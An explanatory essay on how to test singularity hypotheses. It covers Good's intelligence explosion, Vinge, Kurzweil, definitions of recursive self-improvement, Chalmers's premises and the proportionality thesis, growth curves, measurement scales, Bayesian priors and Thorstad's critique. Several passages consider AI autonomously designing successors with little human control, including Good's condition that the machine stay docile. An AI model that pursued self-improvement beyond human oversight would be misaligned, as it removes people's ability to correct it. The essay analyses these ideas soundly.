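# How to assess singularity hypotheses: testing claims about an event no one has observed

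## What do singularity hypotheses claim?

A singularity hypothesis is a claim that a particular quantity, usually machine intelligence or economic output, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a discontinuity in human history. In the best-known version, which concerns artificial intelligence (AI), machines become good enough at designing machines that each generation produces a more capable one, and humans stop being the most intelligent things on Earth. Mathematicians, novelists, economists and philosophers have proposed different versions of the idea since the middle of the twentieth century.

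### From Good to Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good made the standard argument for the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". Many quotations of this line omit Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes the condition in a longer extract, in which Good also judges it more probable than not that someone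 will build such a machine within the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. The word "singularity" was already in use. In 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann saying that technical progress was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, and tied the word to the creation of minds greater than human. He thought such minds might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He argued that progress would speed up once these minds drove it, and that people would reach a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

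Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought a third version to a wide public in the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It rests on a "law of accelerating returns" that Kurzweil had formulated a few years earlier. According to *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), Kurzweil argues that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies the methods that create the next, so progress is exponential. Success also attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, and a new one then takes over. Kurzweil expects human biology eventually to merge with technology, whereas Good expects machines to surpass people.

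By 2009 these claims had drawn much criticism, some of it dismissing them as pseudo-science. In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), the computer scientist Amnon Eden found that much of this criticism had settled nothing because nobody was clear which claims were being criticised. Eden organised conference sessions on the subject in Barcelona and Munich. Eden's (2010) questions for the Munich meeting included what exactly the hypothesis claims, what is supposed to be accelerating, and whether any evidence could refute or corroborate it. In 2012 Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart published an edited book, *The Singularity Hypotheses*. The editors worried that the many speculative forecasts had cast doubt on the scientific rigour of the whole subject, so they printed opposing views together. Seventeen of the nineteen essays after the introduction have at least one reply. Theodore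 Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" has replies from both Vinge and Kurzweil.

### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

The book also supplied a definition that makes the claims easier to test. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, adopts it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A singularity hypothesis names a quantity, claims that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. (Eden's later report puts superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, in place of the open slot for a quantity. That is narrower, and it would shut out versions that are purely about the economy.)

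Authors base their singularity hypotheses on very different quantities. Good uses machine intelligence. Kurzweil, according to Eden, uses the number of computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. The economist Robin Hanson uses the output of the world economy, and the physicist Eric Chaisson uses the rate at which energy flows through a given mass, whether in a galaxy or an aeroplane.

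The third slot varies just as much. Good places the break at the point where machines surpass their makers. Vinge places it where people can no longer predict what happens next, which is a claim about the limits of human knowledge and could hold at many different speeds of growth. Economists tend to set a number, and *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several that are far apart. William Nordhaus dates the singularity to when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, which means output doubles in a little under four years. Hanson has written of a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a week and a month. Even doubling once a month would multiply output about 4,000 times in a year. An economy growing at 25 percent a year would meet Nordhaus's definition but fall far short of the rates Hanson describes.

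Sandberg counted nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. In one of them, the singularity is the point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, so evidence of a coming slowdown would support that version and count against Good's. Most versions conflict less directly. Cheaper computing is evidence for Kurzweil's curve, but it is evidence for an intelligence explosion only if it makes machines better at designing machines. A fast economy does not require an intelligence explosion either. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, in a passage that Cunningham quotes, argue that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also allow for the reverse, in which AI improves rapidly at the narrow skills used in AI research while its broader economic usefulness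 lags.

Accelerating growth and discontinuity can also occur without each other. Chaisson accepts that the chosen quantity is accelerating, and even that superintelligence will emerge, but sees no reason to rank that step above earlier ones in cosmic history. Sandberg describes the opposite case, which comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low level. People notice little while it is far below their own. Then it passes through the fairly narrow range of human ability, and the world changes abruptly even though progress has not sped up. Establishing one part of a singularity hypothesis therefore does not establish the rest.

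### Four kinds of growth

"Accelerating" is ambiguous because growth can mean either the amount or the percentage added each year. A quantity can accelerate in the first sense without doing so in the second.

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so doubling always takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve. In the formulas below, *A* is the quantity, *dA/dt* is the speed at which it changes, *K* is the ceiling, and *b*, *k* and *g* are positive constants. The last column gives the time each curve needs to rise a thousandfold if it starts out growing at 2 percent a year.

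| Growth | Formula | Percentage growth rate | Time to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *dA/dt = b* | falls | about 50,000 years |
| Exponential | *dA/dt = kA* | constant | almost 350 years |
| Hyperbolic | *dA/dt = kA²* | rises with *A* | just under 50 years |
| Logistic | *dA/dt = gA(K − A)* | falls towards zero | never, unless *K* is more than a thousand times the start |

Solving the equation in the hyperbolic row gives *A(t) = A₀/(1 − kA₀t)*, where *A₀* is the starting value. The denominator reaches zero, and *A* grows without bound, as *t* approaches *1/(kA₀)*, which is 50 years here. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second twelve and a half, and the third a little over six. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 50 years. The curve passes a thousand times its starting value only about 18 days before the end. The square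 in the formula is the simplest case of *dA/dt = kAʳ*, which gives a finite date for any power *r* above 1 and an ordinary exponential for *r* = 1.

Much therefore depends on which growth curve an author has in mind. Thorstad points out that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes about 20. By Thorstad's account, intelligence in the hyperbolic model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad's case against the hypothesis is mostly directed at growth assumptions this strong.

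Some growth is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example *dA/dt = A log A*, whose solution is an exponential of an exponential. It eventually outgrows every ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date. Kurzweil's law, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially, belongs in this category if taken literally. Evidence that a trend is faster than exponential would therefore not be enough to show that it will reach infinity at a finite date.

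Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" suggests this and has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. Eden traces the metaphor more to black holes, whose interiors outside observers cannot see, than to the mathematics of infinity. People who use hyperbolic models generally mean that the curve fits for a while, until something intervenes. How far up the curve that happens is an open question. World population, for example, grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and the United Nations now projects that it will level off. Exponential and logistic curves are nearly identical in their early stretch, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from early data alone.

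### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The process that is supposed to drive an intelligence explosion has its own name, recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Yudkowsky popularised the term in the 2000s. By 2026 AI companies were using it in public statements about their own work, and it had acquired a wide range of meanings. All of them involve AI contributing to the development of better AI. They disagree on how much more the term requires:

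- Any contribution at all. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term for AI systems that help train their successors, a definition Willison (2026) attaches to a running collection of posts. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is equally inclusive and counts cases where people still do almost all the work, as well as cases where the gains soon fizzle out.
- A compounding speed-up of the AI companies' own productivity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls this the "prosaic" version, in a newsletter that Cunningham quotes.
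- AI that designs and builds the next generation "with little human intervention", the wording in Fortune (2026).
- A closed loop in which every round yields a bigger improvement than the last and friction never wears the gains away. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, sets these conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, and expects real AI development to fail them.
- Full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor entirely by itself.
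- A system that rewrites the very algorithm it is running on. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that this is what Yudkowsky meant in 2008, and that AI doing AI research is something else.

The definitions of RSI measure different things, so they don't form a single scale from weak to strong. Willison, Fortune and Anthropic ask how much of the work people still do, Lambert asks whether progress speeds up, and Lermen asks what gets changed. Autonomy and acceleration need not go together, since a fully autonomous system might improve its successors by less each time, and a laboratory full of human researchers with good enough tools might keep accelerating for years. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does treat RSI as a matter of degree, with "progress toward RSI" at one end and "full RSI" at the other.

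Whether recursive self-improvement has arrived depends on how it is defined. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That clearly meets the first definition in the list but not Anthropic's own, and the company wrote "We are not there yet".

Cunningham and colleagues, who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stopped using the term in a technical sense because of this confusion. Two of them explain the decision in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where both work. The group asks instead about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress in AI that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. They distinguish this from AI's ability to do research as well as people at the same cost, because research can be fully automated and still slow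 down if new ideas become hard enough to find. Good ignored that possibility when he wrote "unquestionably". Cunningham and colleagues also reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, a much stricter use than Good's, so even with this more careful vocabulary, readers need to check what each author means.

### An event with no past cases

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and on most accounts one would happen once or never. Forecasters therefore have no past record from which to work out a frequency, whereas flood forecasters can use earlier floods.

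Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to test singularity hypotheses. Good forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. The forecast failed, which is mild evidence against Good's sense of timing but hardly affects the argument about machines designing machines, since that argument includes no date. Vinge's predicted period ends in 2030. If it passes without a singularity, a defender can pick a later date, and a hypothesis with no deadline can survive any number of uneventful years. Waiting would be hardly more useful if a singularity did occur. Vinge expected the triggering event to surprise perhaps even the researchers responsible, and the human era to end within months or days. People would then learn the answer when they could do little about it, which would be a serious problem if the machine didn't meet Good's condition that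 it be docile.

Vinge listed symptoms that could be checked before the event. If the singularity was on its way, automation should take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas should spread ever faster. If it was not, improvements in computer hardware should level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would have failed to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. But these symptoms don't distinguish well between a coming singularity and steady progress. Machines would also take over skilled work if computers kept improving at a steady pace and no explosion came, so seeing them do it is only weak evidence for Vinge's view. A sharper test needs something observable now that is much more probable if an explosion is coming than if progress stays steady. Finding it requires knowing which parts of the hypothesis can be tested by observation.

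## Which parts are conceptual and which are empirical?

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. The list also makes it easier to separate claims that are true by definition or follow by logic from claims that depend on facts someone would have to measure.

### Three premises and a qualification

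Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, a ban on research, or machines whose goals don't lead them to build successors.

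The conclusion follows logically from the premises. But a philosopher who heard the argument as a lecture complained that its three main terms had no definitions, and that "absent defeaters" reduced it to the claim that something will happen unless something prevents it. The published paper answers most of this. It defines the terms, although one definition relies on a comparison with a mouse's intelligence and gives no units for it. It also limits what counts as a defeater, because counting anything that would prevent a singularity would make the conclusion nearly trivial. For example, if machines stop improving because each improvement is harder to find than the last, that doesn't count as a defeater, and the argument has failed.

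Shortages are harder to classify. In a footnote, Chalmers admits that a lack of resources might keep a system from using an ability, or might mean that it never had the ability. If AI stalls for lack of electricity, a defender could call the shortage a defeater and keep all three premises, while a critic could say that premise 3 was false. Anyone testing the argument should decide beforehand how to count such a case.

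Premise 1 rests on two arguments. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and that the emulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments depend on facts about brains, evolution and engineering. Some philosophers object that an emulation could behave like a person while lacking understanding or consciousness. Chalmers removes this objection by definition, stipulating that behaviour alone will count as intelligence. That seems fair here, since a machine that acted with superhuman intelligence would change the world whether or not it was conscious.

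In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave the argument from evolution a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and that any beings who wondered about this would live on one of them. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. By definition, extending a method that produces human-level AI produces AI+. Whether the first human-level AI will come from an extendible method is an empirical question. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same drawback, because copying a brain more accurately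 doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, since people could improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer.

### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 contains Good's idea of machines designing better machines. Chalmers imagines a series in which each machine creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a fixed amount, delta. If delta is a fixed ratio and the series continues, then by mathematical induction it will pass any multiple of human intelligence. With gains of 10 percent, for example, the 49th generation would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point.

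Induction can't show that each machine will be able to create such a successor. That claim depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design must also be at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design.

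This claim about returns does not follow from the meaning of "intelligence". In Chalmers's example of how it could fail, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is still more intelligent than its creator, which is all that Good's reasoning establishes, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Whether machines become a hundred times as intelligent or stop at 21 percent depends on how much of each gain carries over to the next generation, which only measurement can determine.

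The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the definitions already require every gain to be at least delta. That is correct, but the question then becomes whether the next machine in the series will exist. Chalmers also recounts a parody that a teacher in one of his audiences suggested. If people trained a "superteacher" who was better at teaching than any existing teacher, the superteacher could train still better ones, because training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but a teacher who is 10 percent better need not turn out pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain may make the gains shrink. Designing machines may well differ from teaching in both respects, but that difference would be a fact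 about machines and brains, not about the logic of the argument.

Logic doesn't refute premise 3 either. Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, and so can never reach AI++. Chalmers answered that a single class could contain mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and still leave plenty of room for greater intelligence.

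Chalmers offers only slight evidence for the thesis. He expects a 10 percent gain in intelligence to produce breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent in the next generation. He adds that Alan Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person made the difference between producing a computer and producing nothing of importance. Thorstad criticises this example for, among other things, confusing intelligence with the ability to design. In 2012 Chalmers called the thesis the key issue and regretted that none of the commentators had focused on it. At least one seems to have come close, since Uziel Awret (2012) reports in the *Introduction* to the collected commentaries that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had argued for diminishing returns in design ability.

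Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't determine how fast intelligence would grow. If each of the 49 generations takes two years, a hundredfold gain takes 98 years, and intelligence grows exponentially at about 5 percent a year. Chalmers also describes a series with the same 10 percent gain in intelligence per generation, but in which each machine is also twice as fast as its creator. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all 49 fit into less than four years. Chalmers therefore treats an explosion of intelligence and an explosion of speed as logically independent, and bases the "soon after" in premise 3 on a separate expectation that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the brain.

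### Is intelligence a single quantity?

The phrase "ten percent more intelligent" makes sense only if intelligence comes in amounts. Thorstad grants this for the sake of argument, but cites three of the 2012 commentators, Chris Nunn, Jesse Prinz and Francis Heylighen, for doubts about general intelligence or its application to AI. As Awret summarises them, Nunn holds that information depends on context, which makes intelligence harder to define, and Heylighen holds that the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment. Prinz's essay may be less relevant, since both Awret and Chalmers summarise it as an argument about whether we already live in a computer simulation.

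Chalmers replied to Heylighen and Nunn that designers could give an AI a body and a culture, or simulate an environment along with the brain. This answers the worry that AI would lack something essential, but not the worry that an ability which varies with its surroundings has no single amount.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop that worry much further. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine the enormous number of goals and environments into one score. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car can't make a legal chess move. They point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is a scale on which to measure it.

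The way scores are weighted can change whether a machine ranks above a person. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of two tests, and a machine scores 90 on one and 20 on the other. The machine is ahead by 55 to 50 on the ordinary average, but the person is ahead by 50 to about 42 on the geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together), which penalises low scores more heavily. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which treats general intelligence as adequate ability across many domains, compares real AI models under a range of averaging rules.

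But if the machine had scored 90 and 60, it would have been ahead on any sensible average. So the objection is strong against claims about how much more intelligent a machine is, but much weaker against the claim that a machine could surpass people at everything, which is how Good defined ultraintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture, but that is a forecast about machines and doesn't follow from the concept of intelligence.

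Researchers can also measure whether AI systems that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. In a typical set of mental tests, a single statistical factor accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation between people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same method to AI models released from 2019 to 2025. Among the 19 models with scores on all five of the main tests, which covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation.

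Krakauer gives a reason to discount this apparently strong evidence for general intelligence in machines. Later models are better than early ones at everything, so any two abilities will appear closely related. Comparing models from the same period reduces the problem. On a set of four tests, the common factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models designed for step-by-step reasoning arrived. Four models are too few to establish a decline. A common factor also doesn't show how much intelligence a model has. Krakauer's overall score gives 0 to the weakest model in the sample and 100 to the strongest, so a score of 80 doesn't mean a model is twice as intelligent as one with 40.

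### Can the argument do without general intelligence?

Chalmers foresaw the objection and restated the argument in terms of two particular capacities, G and H. G is self-amplifying, so systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G still. H is something people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can create systems with more G than their own, then, absent defeaters, G will explode and H will rise with it. *The Singularity – Overview and Framework* (2012), an essay on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, accepts this reply and calls the dispute over general intelligence "a red herring".

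The restated argument is valid and doesn't require a single all-purpose intelligence, but it adds a factual premise, that G and H are linked. Chalmers acknowledges this, and finds a link to scientific ability more plausible than a link to happiness. The evidence from AI models is mixed. Krakauer found positive correlations between every pair of tests with enough data, but the correlation between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge was only 0.04. The coding test may have become too easy for the models that took both, which would weaken the correlation by bunching their scores near the top.

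The formal restatement doesn't remove the need for measurement either. It requires only that the numbers for G put systems in the right order, with a higher number for a greater capacity. Chalmers mentions a stricter condition, that the size of the numbers should match the degree of the capacity, but leaves it optional. Without it, self-amplification is too easy to achieve. For example, the machines in the series above that stalls at 21 percent could be numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These numbers are in the right order, and each machine creates one with twice its own number, so G explodes while the machines hardly improve.

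The premise about H blocks this trick, as long as H is measured in its own units. For instance, machines that stall at 21 percent above their starting point will not find ten times as many useful drugs a year, no matter what scores we assign them. So the argument does not have to rely on general intelligence, but only if someone measures a capacity that matters and finds that it keeps rising with G.

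Readers can easily mistake a factual assumption of this sort for a definition. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the hypothesis by Tom Davidson and a co-author, assumes that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the effective computing power available to run them. This may seem true by definition, because twice as many copies of an AI would be twice as many researchers. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, so a company staffed by them would soon run into diminishing returns. One author agreed that the assumption was not strictly a conceptual truth, but still thought it approximately right, because researchers can retrain and come up with new ideas.

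### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose a machine rated 100 can design one rated 200, and a machine rated 200 can design one rated 400. Doubling the designer's rating doubles the rating of its design, as the proportionality thesis requires. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the designers are rated 2 and 2.30, and their designs 2.30 and 2.60. The better designer is now 15 percent ahead of the other, but its design is only 13 percent ahead, so the thesis is false on this scale even though the machines are the same.

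Chalmers's remedy is to allow only measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. Intuition can rule out absurd scales, but it does little to help decide whether one machine is 13 or 15 percent more intelligent than another.

Growth curves have the same problem. Suppose two AI systems each start with a capability of 1. One improves exponentially and gets ten times better every five years. The other improves hyperbolically, and its capability reaches infinity in year 10. The table also shows their scores on a test where a system with capability *A* gets 100 × *A*/(*A* + 1) percent.

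| Year | Exponential: capability | Logarithm | Test score | Hyperbolic: capability | Logarithm | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 90.9% | 2 | 0.30 | 66.7% |
| 9 | 63 | 1.80 | 98.4% | 10 | 1 | 90.9% |
| 9.9 | 95 | 1.98 | 99.0% | 100 | 2 | 99.0% |
| 9.99 | 99.5 | 2.00 | 99.0% | 1,000 | 3 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 99.0% | infinite | infinite | 100% |

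Taking logarithms turns the exponential curve into a straight line that rises by 0.2 a year. The hyperbolic curve still goes to infinity in year 10, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. The test scores show neither pattern. The exponential system's score seems to level off after year 5, while the hyperbolic system's score climbs towards full marks by no more than ten points a year. About five weeks before the hyperbolic curve goes to infinity, the two scores are the same to one decimal place.

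Real tests have ceilings too. Krakauer fitted curves to the best AI scores over time on five benchmarks. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the best fit was an S-shaped curve that levels off at 94 percent. For GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, it was an S-shaped curve that levels off at 92 percent. Scores have to flatten as they near 100 percent, so these curves are not evidence that the underlying abilities are slowing down. For the coding test HumanEval, the best curve levels off at 104 percent, which is above the maximum possible score.

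The choice of scale also affects one of the sceptics' arguments. Thorstad cites research that found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in performance, including in Elo ratings for chess and Go. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year, so its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. However, few people would call a player with ten times the odds ten times as intelligent, and the point about Elo doesn't apply to Thorstad's other examples, such as protein folding and weather prediction.

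Defenders face the same difficulty. Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence instead rose by one step with each doubling of hardware, it would have risen by just 25 steps. Thorstad asks anyone who accepts the larger figure to explain what "intelligence" then means, and why so much of it should bring the powers that the hypothesis predicts. Anyone who prefers the smaller figure needs to give an explanation as well.

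Several claims do not depend on the choice of scale, as long as every scale ranks systems in the same order. These include which of two systems is more capable and the date on which one overtakes a given person or machine. Whether a system counts as AI+ is also independent of scale, because it only has to rank above the most intelligent human. AI++ does depend on the scale, since "as far beyond" compares distances, unless someone defines it by a list of things it can do. The central part of the hyperbolic claim, that the system will pass every level, however high, before a fixed date, is independent of scale. Claims about percentages, the proportionality thesis and the label "exponential" all need a scale that somebody has justified. So does the statement that progress is accelerating, unless the system passes every level before a fixed date.

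One option is to choose a quantity that already has natural units. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes economic models that use the computational efficiency of AI, so that doubling it doubles the amount of AI labour the same computing power can supply. But these models describe an explosion of labour, with ever more workers of the same intelligence. Another option is to measure generation time, the time from one AI to its successor. The same paper shows that capability can't reach infinity at a finite date unless generation time rapidly approaches zero. Researchers can measure generation time in months without agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

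## How much evidence should it take to believe one?

Suppose researchers agreed on a scale and then found that AI systems were improving their successors. How much more likely this should make an intelligence explosion seem depends partly on how probable people thought one was beforehand. Statisticians call this the prior probability, and much of the dispute between sceptics and defenders is about how high it should be.

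### Priors and likelihood ratios

Bayes's theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest to use with odds. A probability of 20 percent, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

*odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose two people hear that an AI system has designed a better successor with little human help, and they agree that this news is ten times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if it isn't. The first person had given an explosion a probability of 1 percent, so odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent. The second had started at 20 percent, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, or about 71 percent. Although they agree on the strength of the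 evidence, the first still thinks an explosion is unlikely and the second now expects one.

Of 10,000 imaginary worlds, the first person would expect 100 to be heading for an explosion. If the news turns up in half of those and in a twentieth of the other 9,900, then 50 worlds have the news and an explosion, and 495 have the news and no explosion. False alarms outnumber true ones because far more worlds were not heading for an explosion to begin with.

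Enough evidence will overcome a low prior. To reach even odds, a person who starts at 20 percent needs a likelihood ratio of 4, one who starts at 1 percent needs 99, and one who starts at one in 10,000 needs nearly 10,000. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would take the person who starts at 1 percent to about 50 percent and the person who starts at 20 percent to 96. Independent evidence is hard to get in this field, since two test scores from one AI model are largely the same evidence counted twice.

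### Five reasons for a low prior

Thorstad opens the case against the singularity hypothesis with the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means that a claim has a low prior probability, so the slogan is Bayes's rule in words. He applies it to the strong claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds that of mice. Showing that such growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations favour it, would not be enough. However, he never says how low the prior is, so nobody can work out how much evidence would satisfy him.

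His other four reasons explain why growth of this kind would be unusual, so they are grounds for the low prior. A reader who lowers the hypothesis's probability once for being extraordinary and again for each of the four reasons is counting some of the same considerations twice.

One of the four is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The first fish are shallow and easily fooled, and the later ones take hours or weeks to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

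The best-known figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measured research effort and its results across industries, products and firms. It found effort rising and research productivity falling in almost every case it examined. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

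Thorstad grants that AI systems doing research would have one advantage over people. Part of the difficulty for people is that each generation has more to learn before it can contribute, and machines handle large stocks of knowledge well. But he holds that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, whoever does the research. Even a mild decline in research productivity would become severe when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

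Bottlenecks are another reason. However much engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work, the remaining tenth takes as long as before, so the whole algorithm can run at most ten times faster. Thorstad takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and extends it to everything involved in improving AI, including mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion. But the arithmetic shows only that a bottleneck limits the speedup. A laboratory that reached a tenfold limit would stop accelerating, but the world would still have to cope with ten years of progress in a single year.

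Physical limits also stop growth. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, denser chips are hard to keep cool, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet obstacles like these eventually. He is surely right that growth can't continue forever, but hardly anyone believed it would. We can't infer much from these obstacles about how high the limit is. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so human-level intelligence is physically possible on very little power, and no one has calculated how far above that level the limit lies.

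The last of Thorstad's reasons is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than its inputs. His evidence from chess ratings depends heavily on the choice of scale, as the previous section explained, but he also cites scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's error in predicting text falls as its developers use more computing power. In the version that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, ten times the computing power reduces the error by about 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. If intelligence improved at that pace, it could still grow exponentially, but computing power would have to double about twenty times for every doubling of intelligence. Thorstad makes the stronger claim that exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. This would follow if each doubling of computing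 power added only a fixed amount of intelligence, but it doesn't follow from the scaling laws.

Prediction error isn't a direct measure of intelligence, since a small drop in error can separate a model that can't write working software from one that can. Defenders of a singularity hypothesis avoid this problem if they count AI research labour instead of measuring intelligence. If the price of that labour falls fast enough, the amount of research could grow explosively without any single system becoming a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

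### Do Chalmers and Bostrom meet the burden?

Thorstad claims that these obstacles place a burden of proof on those who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion, and that the two leading philosophical defences don't meet it. He does not claim that the obstacles make an explosion impossible.

Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis, which links gains in intelligence to proportionate gains in design ability, is the example of Alan Turing. Thorstad objects that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, and that Turing is a single point on a long curve. He is also the point most favourable to the thesis, since he worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in the 1940s. They deny that returns will stay high through dozens of rounds of self-improvement, and one observation from the first round is almost no evidence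 that they will.

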